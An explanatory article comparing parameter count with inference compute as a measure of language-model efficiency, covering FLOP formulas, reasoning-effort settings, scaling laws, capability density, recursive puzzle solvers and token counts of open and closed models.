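# Inference compute versus parameter count as a measure of AI model efficiency

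## What parameters, tokens and FLOPs are, and what reasoning models changed

A large language model produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Its parameter count, the usual measure of its size, is the number of learned weights it contains. Inference compute is the arithmetic a computer performs when the trained model answers a query. For several years the parameter count was a fair guide to both inference compute and quality. Most answers were of similar length, so a model with ten times the weights did about ten times the arithmetic, and it usually gave better answers. Since late 2024 developers have trained models to write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and the same model can now use a hundred times more arithmetic on one question than on another. Researchers disagree about which number, if any, should now be used to measure a model's efficiency.

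### Weights, tokens and operations

A parameter, or weight, is one adjustable number inside the model. During training, a computer runs the model over a very large amount of text, checks how well it predicted each next piece, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers normally freeze the weights after training. Inference is running the trained model to answer queries, and inference compute is the computation this takes. Many papers call it "test-time compute".

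Models process text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A forward pass runs the text through every layer of the model and produces a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs another pass, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 forward passes.

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of two numbers that a computer stores with a fractional part. FLOPs, with a small s, is a count of operations, while FLOPS means operations per second and describes the speed of a chip.

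Nearly all the arithmetic in a forward pass consists of multiplying tables of weights by lists of numbers. To multiply one row of weights, w₁ to wₙ, by an input list, x₁ to xₙ, the computer calculates w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition to the running sum, so a model that uses all of its N parameters performs about 2N FLOPs per token. Such a model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion FLOPs per token, or about 70 trillion for a 500-token answer. This estimate leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier text, which is small for short texts and grows with the length of the earlier text.

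Processing the prompt and generating the answer differ in a way the rule does not capture. The computer can process all the tokens of a prompt together, but it has to generate the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. The software stores intermediate results in a cache to avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step. Each token takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic in both phases, but generation uses the chip less efficiently because the chip must fetch the weights from memory again for every step. Prices follow machine time more closely than arithmetic. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens for its flagship GPT-6.2 Astra, $40 per million output tokens, and only $0.40 per million input tokens already in the cache, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, which tests models and tracks their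 prices.

The 2N rule applies directly to a dense model, which uses every weight for every token. Many recent models instead have a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, in which some layers contain parallel blocks called "experts" and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, N has to mean the active parameters, the weights that process a given token. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, an open-weight model from OpenBMB, has 15 billion weights in total and 2.5 billion active, the two numbers in its name. It needs about 5 billion FLOPs per token, while a dense model of the same total size would need 30 billion, but it still needs enough memory to hold all 15 billion weights.

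### Chains of thought and reasoning models

A model applies the same number of layers to every token, however hard the question. One way around this limit is to let it use more tokens. In chain-of-thought prompting, introduced in 2022, the user asks the model to write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Each step requires more forward passes, and later passes can use the text that earlier ones produced.

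A reasoning model does this without being asked, because its developer has trained it to. OpenAI popularised such models with o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek followed about four months later with R1 and a public account of its training. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* describes the method. The model attempts mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check, and receives a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek did not grade the intermediate steps, yet this training was enough for the model to start backtracking and correcting its own mistakes in the text it wrote. Most current language models have gone through some version of this training. Raschka cautions that "reasoning" is a technical label and does not imply that the process resembles human thought.

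OpenAI says its reasoning models can generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. It bills these as output tokens, although its API does not display them. By the 2N rule, the 70-billion-parameter model above uses 42 trillion FLOPs to generate 300 tokens and 4,200 trillion to generate 30,000. Parameter count alone therefore no longer shows which model used more compute. A dense model a tenth of that size uses 420 trillion FLOPs to generate 30,000 tokens, ten times as many as the larger model uses to generate 300.

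More computation does not always produce a better answer. *Reasoning on a Budget*, a survey by Alomrani, Zhang and colleagues (2025), points out that reasoning models often write long chains of thought for trivial questions such as 1+1. A second survey, *Efficient Reasoning Models* by Feng, Ma and Wang (2025), cites evidence that overlong chains can accumulate errors and lower accuracy.

A model can use extra inference compute on a question in two basic ways. Serial inference extends a single attempt, with each step building on the last. Parallel inference makes several separate attempts and chooses an answer by majority vote (self-consistency) or by having a second model score the candidates and keeping the best (best-of-N). Parallel attempts can run at the same time, so the user waits little longer than for one. Total compute still grows with the number of attempts, so 128 attempts of 2,000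 tokens each generate 256,000 tokens for one answer. According to Alomrani and colleagues, the gains tend to level off at around 128 samples. The method also depends on the model producing a correct attempt at least sometimes, and on the selection step choosing it.

The same survey reports that reasoning models, which work serially, scale better than purely parallel methods. It offers the plausible explanation that later computation can use earlier results, but adds that problems with several branching lines of argument may gain from both approaches. In practice, developers combine serial and parallel methods. Majority voting, for example, works with a reasoning model just as it does with an ordinary one.

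### Reasoning effort

Early reasoning models such as R1 wrote at length regardless of the prompt. Current ones usually have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how long the model reasons without changing its weights. OpenAI's guide lists values from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", though the available values vary by model.

Models learn to follow the effort setting during training. Developers put an effort label in the prompt and, during reinforcement learning, penalize the model for each token it writes. The penalty is large for low-effort labels and small or zero for high-effort ones. Raschka gives the example of Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab whose effort label is a number between 0 and 1. In outline, the reward is the score for a correct answer minus a per-token penalty λ(e), where λ falls as the requested effort e rises. Thinking Machines has not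 published the exact formula. Developers can also fine-tune the model on sample answers of the desired length for each label. After training, the model responds to the label alone. Adding the same label to the prompt of a model without this training would not have the same effect.

An effort level influences how much a model reasons but doesn't set an exact amount. At any one setting, OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, its Claude models skip reasoning on simple tasks at the lowest effort level and have no constraint on reasoning depth at the highest. Users who want a firm ceiling have to set a separate token limit. If an OpenAI model reaches that limit before it begins its visible answer, the customer pays for the reasoning but gets no answer.

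### One set of weights, many costs and many scores

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. Sol's tokens cost a quarter as much as Astra's. The older GPT-6 Luna ranks below both, and at launch it cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Each model has several effort levels. OpenAI did not disclose the parameter count of GPT-6 Astra, the direct predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, so outsiders could not rank it by size.

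OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's scores at every effort level on its Intelligence Index, a composite test. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, knowledge work, coding, science and a general category of factual and reasoning questions each make up a quarter of the score.

| Effort level | Index score | Output tokens, whole index (millions) | Minutes per task |
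|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 |

All five rows describe the same set of weights. Going from low to medium effort uses about 77% more output tokens and adds nine points, while going from xhigh to max uses 68% more and adds two. The cost per task also rises, from $1.42 at low effort, in the Korean edition of Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, to $6.24 at max. Output tokens account for only part of that cost, since at max effort the model also processed 1.68 billion input tokens over the index, about 31 for every token it produced.

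GPT-6 Astra's score differs by 14 points between its lowest and highest settings, more than the five-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Sol also matches GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 at about 15% of the cost per task.

Effort can also reverse the order of cost between two models. In the blog post *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) asked both models, at three effort settings each, to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Astra's drawings cost 11.55 cents at high effort, 17.70 at xhigh and 88.71 at max, while Sol's cost 2.41, 6.74 and 13.69 cents at the same settings. Sol was cheaper at each setting, but Sol at max cost more than Astra at high. These are single drawings, and another run would give somewhat different figures, but chance is unlikely to explain a 37-fold spread between the cheapest and the most expensive.

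### The Pareto frontier

When each model has several costs and several scores, ranking models requires a rule for comparing them on two scales. The usual rule, borrowed from economics, is the Pareto frontier. A system is on the frontier if no other system scores at least as high for the same cost or less while being strictly better on one of the two. Along the frontier, a higher score always costs more. A system off the frontier is a worse deal than some available alternative.

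OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, has three models: Luna (the smallest), Terra, and Sol (the largest). Artificial Analysis reported in *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) that for every effort level of Terra, some level of Luna or Sol either scored higher at no extra cost or scored the same for less. Raschka notes that a smaller model in this family at high effort can sometimes match a larger one at low effort.

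Which models lie on the frontier depends on how cost is measured. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) found that every effort level of GPT-6.1 Sol, a September 2026 model, lay on the frontier when cost was measured in dollars, but only the low and medium levels did when it was measured in output tokens. Dollars are also a flawed measure of compute because a seller can change its prices overnight. OpenAI halved the token price between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol and credited improvements to inference and caching, but we can't tell from the price alone how many operations it saved.

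There is no agreement on what should replace or supplement the parameter count. Some people still favor parameters as the measure of a model. Others count actual inference FLOPs, the operations a system performs for one query, including all its tokens and attempts. A third group uses effective inference FLOPs, the operations a fixed reference system would need to reach the same score on the same task. A fourth wants developers to report a score curve, the score as a function of the inference compute allowed, instead of a single number. These groups also disagree about how far longer reasoning can replace a larger model, which models look efficient when all get the same compute, and how much recent progress came from developers using more compute per query.

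## The case for judging a model by its parameter count, and where it fails

Parameter count has the clear advantage of being fixed. The developer sets it when designing the model, and anyone who downloads the weights can check it. It does not change with the difficulty of the question, the effort level or the chip, whereas tokens per query and price per query vary with at least some of these.

Parameter count also determines how much arithmetic a dense model does per token, through the 2N rule, and how much memory its weights need. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and processing text requires additional memory. Rounding each weight to four bits, a form of quantization, shrinks the weights to 35 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality.

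### The scaling laws

Efficiency compares cost with quality, so the case for size also needs a link between size and quality. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied one. They trained Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. For each they measured the loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting text. When the models had enough data and training, the loss followed a power law in the parameter count N:

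L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, which lowers it by about 5%. The trend held over six orders of magnitude in size, and the shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar parameter count. The loss fell with size at nearly the same rate on kinds of text that the models had not trained on. N was therefore a good predictor of the loss.

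Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of training compute, so ten times the compute would be best used to train a model about five times as large on only about twice as much data. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

Earlier advice about training data turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times as much data. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic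 subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. It also needs only a quarter as much arithmetic per token.

Chinchilla shows that two models trained on very different amounts of data can't be ranked by size. But if every developer follows the Chinchilla rule and increases training data in proportion to parameter count, quality rises with size, and ranking the models by size gives the correct order. If their answers are also similar in length, parameter count predicts both how much compute a query takes and how good the answer will be.

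### Size and the price of serving a model

In a 2025 post that they describe as work in progress, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, which studies technical progress in computing, call the number of active parameters the most important factor in the price of serving a model. The arithmetic and memory traffic of a forward pass both grow in proportion to that number.

This lets them separate two causes of falling prices. Developers can reach a given quality with fewer active parameters, and companies can serve each parameter more cheaply. Mixture-of-experts designs, distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) and overtraining (training a small model on far more data than the Chinchilla rule calls for) all reduce the number of active parameters needed. Caching lowers the cost per parameter, and so does speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts several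 tokens and the large one checks them together.

To measure the overall decline, the group took the lowest price that any provider charged for each open-weight model. Any company can host such a model, so competition should push its price close to the cost of running it. They then compared models with similar scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In a regression over all the models, prices fell three- to fourfold a year, while the record-low prices in each score band fell about twelvefold. Because the group used current prices for both old and new models, better chips should explain little of either figure.

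These prices are all per token, so a model that writes twenty times as many tokens as another to reach the same score looks just as cheap if their token prices are equal. The group addressed this gap in a later price study. Input-token prices also fell almost twice as fast as output-token prices, and reasoning consists of output tokens.

### Capability density

Overtraining and better data let small models catch up with older, larger ones, so a fair measure based on size has to ask how much a model does with its weights. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, call this capability density. They take a family of reference models trained in one standard way and fit a function S = f(N), which gives the benchmark score S that a reference model with N parameters would reach. For any other model they then ask how many parameters the reference family would need to match its score,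 and divide by the number it actually has:

density = f⁻¹(S) / N

Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, has a density of about 3, so a reference model would need roughly 27 billion parameters to do as well. The original Llama, which Meta released in February 2023, has a density below 0.1.

Fitting f takes two steps, because the small models that Xiao and colleagues could train mostly score no better than chance on the benchmarks. They first trained models with between 5 million and 828 million parameters and fitted the loss on benchmark answers as L = aN^−α + bD^−β, where D is the number of training tokens. They then measured loss and score on larger, well-trained models and fitted an S-shaped curve that converts loss to score. Combining the two curves, with D set at one trillion tokens, gives a score for any N.

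Across 29 open-weight models and five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming, the highest recorded density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched Mistral-7B, released four months earlier, with about 35% of the parameters. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

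The exact rate is open to doubt. In the LessWrong post *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), two researchers object that the calibration rests on tiny in-house models and leaves out obvious confounders. They also ask whether the trend simply reflects developers spending more and more training compute on small models. Xiao and colleagues largely agree with that last point, crediting most of the rise to more and better data. Llama-1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. Xiao's group also found that, of the pruned and distilled models they checked, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the model it came from. This is in some tension with FutureTech's view that distillation is one of the ways to save parameters.

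The two trends are also hard to reconcile. Density that doubles every 3.5 months grows about elevenfold a year, and FutureTech's highest estimate for the entire fall in price is about twelvefold. If both were right, the cost per parameter would barely have moved, despite the work on caching and sampling. The benchmarks differ, which may explain some of this, but the density trend probably overstates how fast the typical model improves.

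A larger problem is that density ignores how long a model reasons. Suppose two models with 8 billion parameters each reach a score for which the reference family needs 16 billion, so both have a density of 2. If one writes 500 tokens per answer and the other 10,000, the first uses about 8 trillion FLOPs per query and the second about 160 trillion. The second model's density would rise further if it gained a few points by reasoning even longer. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only base models, which have not yet had reasoning training, with ordinary prompts. They also say that as chains of thought become more important, density should use inference FLOPs instead of parameters.

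### Total and active parameters

It's not clear which parameter count to use for a mixture-of-experts model, because the total determines how much memory it needs and the active count determines how much arithmetic it does. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters, of which roughly 40 billion are active, according to the blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026). By the 2N rule, it performs about 80 billion FLOPs per token. It is almost eleven times as large as a dense model with 70 billion parameters but does only a little more than half as much arithmetic per token. Its capability density would be about 19 times higher if calculated from the active count instead of the total.

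No fixed conversion gives a model's active parameter count from its total, because the ratio of total to active parameters varies by model. It is 19 to 1 in GLM-5.2, 6 to 1 in MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B and about 27 to 1 in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B.

### The same weights, different amounts of work

Even the right parameter count only indicates how much compute one token takes. GPT-6 Astra used more tokens and scored higher at max effort than at low effort, with the same number of parameters.

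The amount of work a model does also varies at a fixed effort setting. In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 a summation question, a squaring question and one that combined the two. The model used 1,197 reasoning tokens on the squaring question and answered it correctly 38% of the time, compared with 817 tokens and 50% on the combined question.

Zhang and colleagues then tested eleven models more systematically. Most used more tokens as the problems required more steps. But when two unrelated mathematics questions were joined into one prompt, the token count was often far from the sum of the counts for each question alone. So even someone who knows a model's size and how hard the question is can't reliably predict how much compute the answer will take.

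### Small models that reuse their weights

The 2N rule assumes that the computer uses each weight once per token. Recursive reasoners, small networks that researchers train to solve puzzles, break that assumption. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, explain how they work. The network keeps an internal state, a list of numbers that holds its current draft of the solution and some working notes. At each step it combines the state with the puzzle to produce a new state:

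z_t = F(z_{t−1}; x)

Here x is the puzzle, z is the state, and F is the network, which uses the same weights at every step. The network can output an answer after any step, with a score that helps decide whether to stop. Running it for a hundred steps takes about a hundred times the arithmetic of one step and adds no parameters.

Shi and colleagues trained one such network, the Tiny Recursive Model, on hard Sudoku puzzles and froze its weights. It solved 86% of the test puzzles with its standard number of steps and 98% with 6,400 steps. On hard mazes, though, the longer run lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 85.1% when the network had to pick its final answer without an outside checker.

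Sizes and scores on the same Sudoku benchmark, which Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Reasoning Models*, collected for their own recursive design and several others, show how little the parameter count reveals here:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| MDLM, fills in a masked grid over many passes | 30 | 3.9% |
| HRM, recursive | 27.3 | 64.1% |
| FLM, refines random noise into a solution | 7 | 13.9% |
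| Flow Reasoning Model, recursive version of FLM | 7 | 99.5% |
| EqR, recursive | 5 | 98.7% |

The largest model performs worst. FLM and the Flow Reasoning Model are the same size, and the difference in their performance comes from feeding each draft solution back into the network and training it to correct its own mistakes. Judged by parameter count, EqR would also be the most efficient, since it solves almost as many puzzles as the Flow Reasoning Model with fewer weights. But Helbling and colleagues estimate that their Flow Reasoning Model reaches EqR's 98.7% accuracy with 44 times fewer inference FLOPs.

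These networks are an extreme case, since each solves only one kind of puzzle and can't hold a conversation. Kaplan and colleagues had already found a milder case in 2020, when transformers that reuse their parameters achieved a slightly lower loss than ordinary ones of the same size but needed more compute per parameter.

### Models whose size nobody publishes

Outsiders usually can't judge the most capable models by parameter count, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models. Researchers can try to infer the sizes from prices and response speeds, but Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the uncertainty of these estimates at more than a factor of two, because they depend on guesses about hardware and software.

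Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tried to estimate a model's size from how well it answers questions about obscure facts. The first version of Li's paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* reran the code and found two problems. The code rounded negative scores up to zero, which raised small models' scores, and about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% range from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper and code in about four days and that no single figure would be honest. The revised paper gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

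The method is also less reliable for cautious models. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to the newer versions declining to answer more often.

### What size still predicts

The total parameter count remains the best guide to what hardware a model needs. The community article *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model that could run on Apple's most expensive MacBook Pro improved between May 2024 and May 2026, even though the laptop had 128 gigabytes of memory at both dates. The best model in 2024 was Llama 3 70B, which scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best in 2026 was a heavily quantized DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 47.

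Parameter count probably also predicts how many facts a model has stored. A model can work out the answer to an algebra problem, but thinking for longer won't recover the year an obscure museum opened if the weights don't store it. Specifying one year from a plausible span of 500 takes about 9 bits of information, and earlier research that Li cites puts a model's storage capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

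Li tested this on 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, using 1,400 questions (later cut to 1,311) in seven tiers of obscurity. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation in scores. Turning on reasoning raised accuracy by an average of only 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models, and it gave no benefit in the most obscure tier. The hard questions are mainly about computer scientists' research fields and the founding dates of institutions, so the result may not hold for every kind of knowledge.

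In mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted factual accuracy better than the active count, explaining 67% of the variation against 41%. That makes sense if the facts are spread across all the experts. The two researchers who checked the work think this comparison exaggerates the difference, because the active counts ranged only from about 10 to 40 billion. When they used each count to estimate a model's true size, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones.

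Li also found that models of a given size haven't become noticeably better at recalling facts since 2023. The capability-density trend would imply a gain of about 1.3 points a month at fixed size, but the measured gain was 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models of the same size did gain about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that demand reasoning. The finding on facts held up in every check the two researchers ran, including controls for developer and model family, though they note that the density trend was never meant to cover factual recall.

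## The case for counting the operations a model performs per query

Parameter count doesn't show how much work a model does on a question, because it leaves out the number of tokens the model writes. The obvious repair is to count the arithmetic itself. On this view, an efficient model is one that scores well for the actual inference FLOPs it uses per query, a quantity with two factors:

FLOPs per query = FLOPs per token × tokens per query

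The model's design largely sets the number of operations per token. The number of tokens depends on the question, the effort setting and how wordy the model is, and it includes the tokens of every attempt if the system makes several. Counting operations per query therefore puts a large model that answers briefly and a small one that reasons at length on the same scale. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) compares 19 open-weight models this way, using a formula that is more exact than the 2N rule, which estimates two operations per parameter for each token.

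### Building the formula

The 2N rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier text, which becomes large in a long chain of thought. The formula includes this work by adding up the operations in each part of the model. It relies on the fact that a table of weights turning a list of a numbers into a list of b numbers holds a × b weights, and that using it once takes 2ab FLOPs.

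A Transformer represents each token as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width, and passes that list through L layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

In the attention part, three tables turn the token's list into a query, a key and a value. Attention compares the query with the keys of earlier tokens to decide how much of each token's value to bring in, and a fourth table processes the result. If all four tables are d × d, they cost 8d² FLOPs. Models divide the width among n_h "heads" that make separate comparisons, and many recent models let several heads share the same keys and values. With only n_kv sets of keys and values, the cost per token in each layer falls to

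F_proj = 4d²(1 + n_kv / n_h)

The feed-forward part expands the list from d numbers to a larger width, d_ff, and shrinks it again. Two tables can do this for 4·d·d_ff FLOPs. Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models use a "gated" version with a third table of the same size, so for them

F_FFN = 6·d·d_ff

In a mixture-of-experts model each token goes through k of the layer's E experts, after a router has scored all of them:

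F_MoE = k × F_FFN + 2dE

The router's share, 2dE, is tiny. The value of d_ff matters much more, and it has to be the width of a single expert. Prucs and colleagues list 6,144 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers with 128 experts each and uses eight experts per token. Experts that wide would hold 232 billion weights, but the model has only about 30 billion. The number makes sense as the combined width of the eight active experts, in which case the feed-forward parts use 3.6 billion FLOPs per token. Treating it as the width of one expert gives 29 billion. If Prucs and colleagues did that, they overstated how much arithmetic this model uses.

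Attention also has a cost that grows with the text. For each earlier token, the computer multiplies the new token's query by the earlier token's key and then adds in a portion of the earlier token's value. Each of these steps takes 2d FLOPs, so a token that looks back at s others costs 4ds FLOPs in every layer. For a prompt of P tokens and an answer of G tokens, the total is

F_context = 4dL × [P² + GP + G(G + 1)/2]

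The three terms in the brackets cover prompt tokens attending to the prompt, answer tokens attending to the prompt, and answer tokens attending to the answer so far. Some newer models replace part of their attention with Mamba layers, which use the same number of operations per token regardless of the length of the text. The formula has a separate term for these layers.

After the last layer, an output table turns the d numbers into a score for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, which costs 2dV. The whole query therefore takes

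F(P, G) = (P + G) × [L(F_proj + F_FFN) + 2dV] + F_context

### An 8-billion-parameter model against a 70-billion one

Meta's Llama 3 8B has a width of 4,096, 32 layers, 32 heads, 8 sets of keys and values, a feed-forward width of 14,336 and a vocabulary of 128,256. It performs the following operations per token, excluding attention over the context:

| Part | Calculation | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|
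| Attention tables | 32 × 4 × 4,096² × 1.25 | 2.7 billion |
| Feed-forward | 32 × 6 × 4,096 × 14,336 | 11.3 billion |
| Output table | 2 × 4,096 × 128,256 | 1.1 billion |
| Total | | 15.0 billion |

The 2N rule gives 16 billion. It overcounts because it includes the table that converts incoming tokens into lists of numbers. This table holds about half a billion weights, but the computer looks up one row for each token and doesn't multiply by it.

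Suppose a model with this layout reads a 500-token prompt and writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. Processing 20,500 tokens at 15.0 billion FLOPs each takes 308 trillion FLOPs. For attention over the context, 4dL is 524,288 and the sum in brackets is 250,000 + 10,000,000 + 200,010,000, or about 210 million. Multiplying them adds 110 trillion FLOPs, for a total of 418 trillion.

A 70-billion-parameter model from the same family might read the same prompt and answer in 1,000 tokens. By the 2N rule it needs 2 × 70 billion × 1,500, or 210 trillion FLOPs, and attention over such a short text adds a few percent at most. So the smaller model, with about a ninth of the parameters, uses twice as much compute. The two would use the same amount if the smaller model stopped after about 11,000 tokens.

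Attention over the context makes up about a quarter of the small model's total, and the 2N rule would have underestimated that total by about a fifth. The gap widens as the context grows. In this layout, a token with about 28,600 others before it takes twice as many operations as the first token. Prucs and colleagues put this part of attention at about 2% of the arithmetic at 512 tokens, 12% at 4,000, 35% at 16,000 and over half at 32,000. The 2N rule is therefore adequate for short answers, but not for long reasoning, which requires the full formula.

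Under the formula, parallel inference also uses slightly less compute, because each attempt attends only to its own short text. If the 8B model writes eight separate attempts of 2,000 tokens and processes the shared prompt once, it uses about 260 trillion FLOPs, compared with 319 trillion for a single attempt of 16,000 tokens.

### How many tokens different models use

Token counts vary between models as well as between questions. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Accuracy* using CogniLoad, a set of artificial logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes several people, then lists 20 to 250 statements that change the clothes, location or other attributes of anyone who meets certain conditions. The model has to work out one attribute of one person after the last statement. Because a program generates the puzzles, the researchers know how many checks and updates an ideal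 solver would need, and can divide a model's token count by that amount of work.

Researchers tested 25 models, giving about 14,000 puzzles to most of those they ran themselves and about 1,400 to those they paid to use. Prompt and answer together could take up at most 32,768 tokens. The models used between 13.7 and 127.0 tokens per unit of work, a ninefold range. The lowest figure, for MiMo-7B-RL, is doubtful because the model's answers averaged 2,048 tokens and were almost the same length whether right or wrong, which suggests that an output limit cut them off. The next lowest is 14.7, so the range is nearly as wide without it.

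Models with similar accuracy can use very different numbers of tokens. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with an average of 6,232 tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75% with 14,416. Gemini ran out of tokens on 23% of the puzzles and got 97% of the rest right. Wrong answers also tended to be longer. Excluding answers that hit the token limit, wrong ones were on average 1.23 times as long as correct ones, and 1.86 times as long for GPT-5. A system can therefore use much of its compute on questions it fails.

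A model's wordiness on one kind of problem seems to partly predict its wordiness on others. Kaiser and colleagues ran 14 of the open-weight models on three more benchmarks, covering arithmetic, proofs and constraint puzzles, and ranked them by tokens per unit of work on each. The correlation between rankings was between 0.43 and 0.79 for every pair of benchmarks, where 1 would mean the same order. These figures are uncertain because they come from only 14 models.

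Kaiser and colleagues summarize efficiency as correct answers per 1,000 generated tokens, and warn that tokens are not the same as total compute. Their own results show why. Four of their models come from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. For the three largest, multiplying the token counts by the 2N rule, with active parameters for the mixture-of-experts model, gives this comparison:

| Model | Puzzles solved | Mean tokens | Correct per 100,000 tokens | FLOPs per puzzle | Correct per 1,000 trillion FLOPs |
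|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 4,383 | 11.5 | 281 trillion | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 45% | 5,105 | 8.8 | 31 trillion | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 6,405 | 6.5 | 102 trillion | 4.0 |

These FLOP counts are rough because they leave out the prompt and attention over the context. Still, the 32-billion-parameter model is the most efficient of the three per token and the least efficient per operation. A large dense model performs far more operations per token than a small one, which a ranking by tokens alone doesn't show.

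*Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, a smaller test by the AI company Nous Research of models available in mid-2025, found that open-weight models generally wrote 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. Mistral's Magistral models used up to ten times as many as the most concise closed models on questions as simple as naming the capital of Australia. On a competition problem about apples on six trees, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. The test had only five knowledge questions, six mathematics problems and a handful of logic puzzles, and developers have since released many models. It does show that training can shorten reasoning considerably, as in gpt-oss-120b, which omits most of the formatting and repeated checking that fills DeepSeek's text.

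### Closed models

Outsiders don't know either factor with confidence for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Li's estimate of GPT-5.5's total size spans a factor of ten, and the active parameter count, which the formula uses, is also unknown.

Although providers report token counts on every bill, these counts are less solid than they look because customers usually can't see the reasoning that the tokens came from. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example in which a single request used 2,624 reasoning tokens, many times the number in the visible answer.

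Nous Research compared the length of each model's returned text with the number of tokens billed. Open-weight models returned about 3 to 3.4 characters per billed token, which is normal for English text. Gemini models returned about one, and OpenAI's and most of Anthropic's models about 0.3, so customers were seeing condensed versions of what these models generated. The separate reasoning token counts that some providers report were less reliable. For some Claude models, the count covered only the condensed version, while for some other models it exceeded the token count of the entire response. Nous Research therefore relied mainly on the billed total for the whole response.

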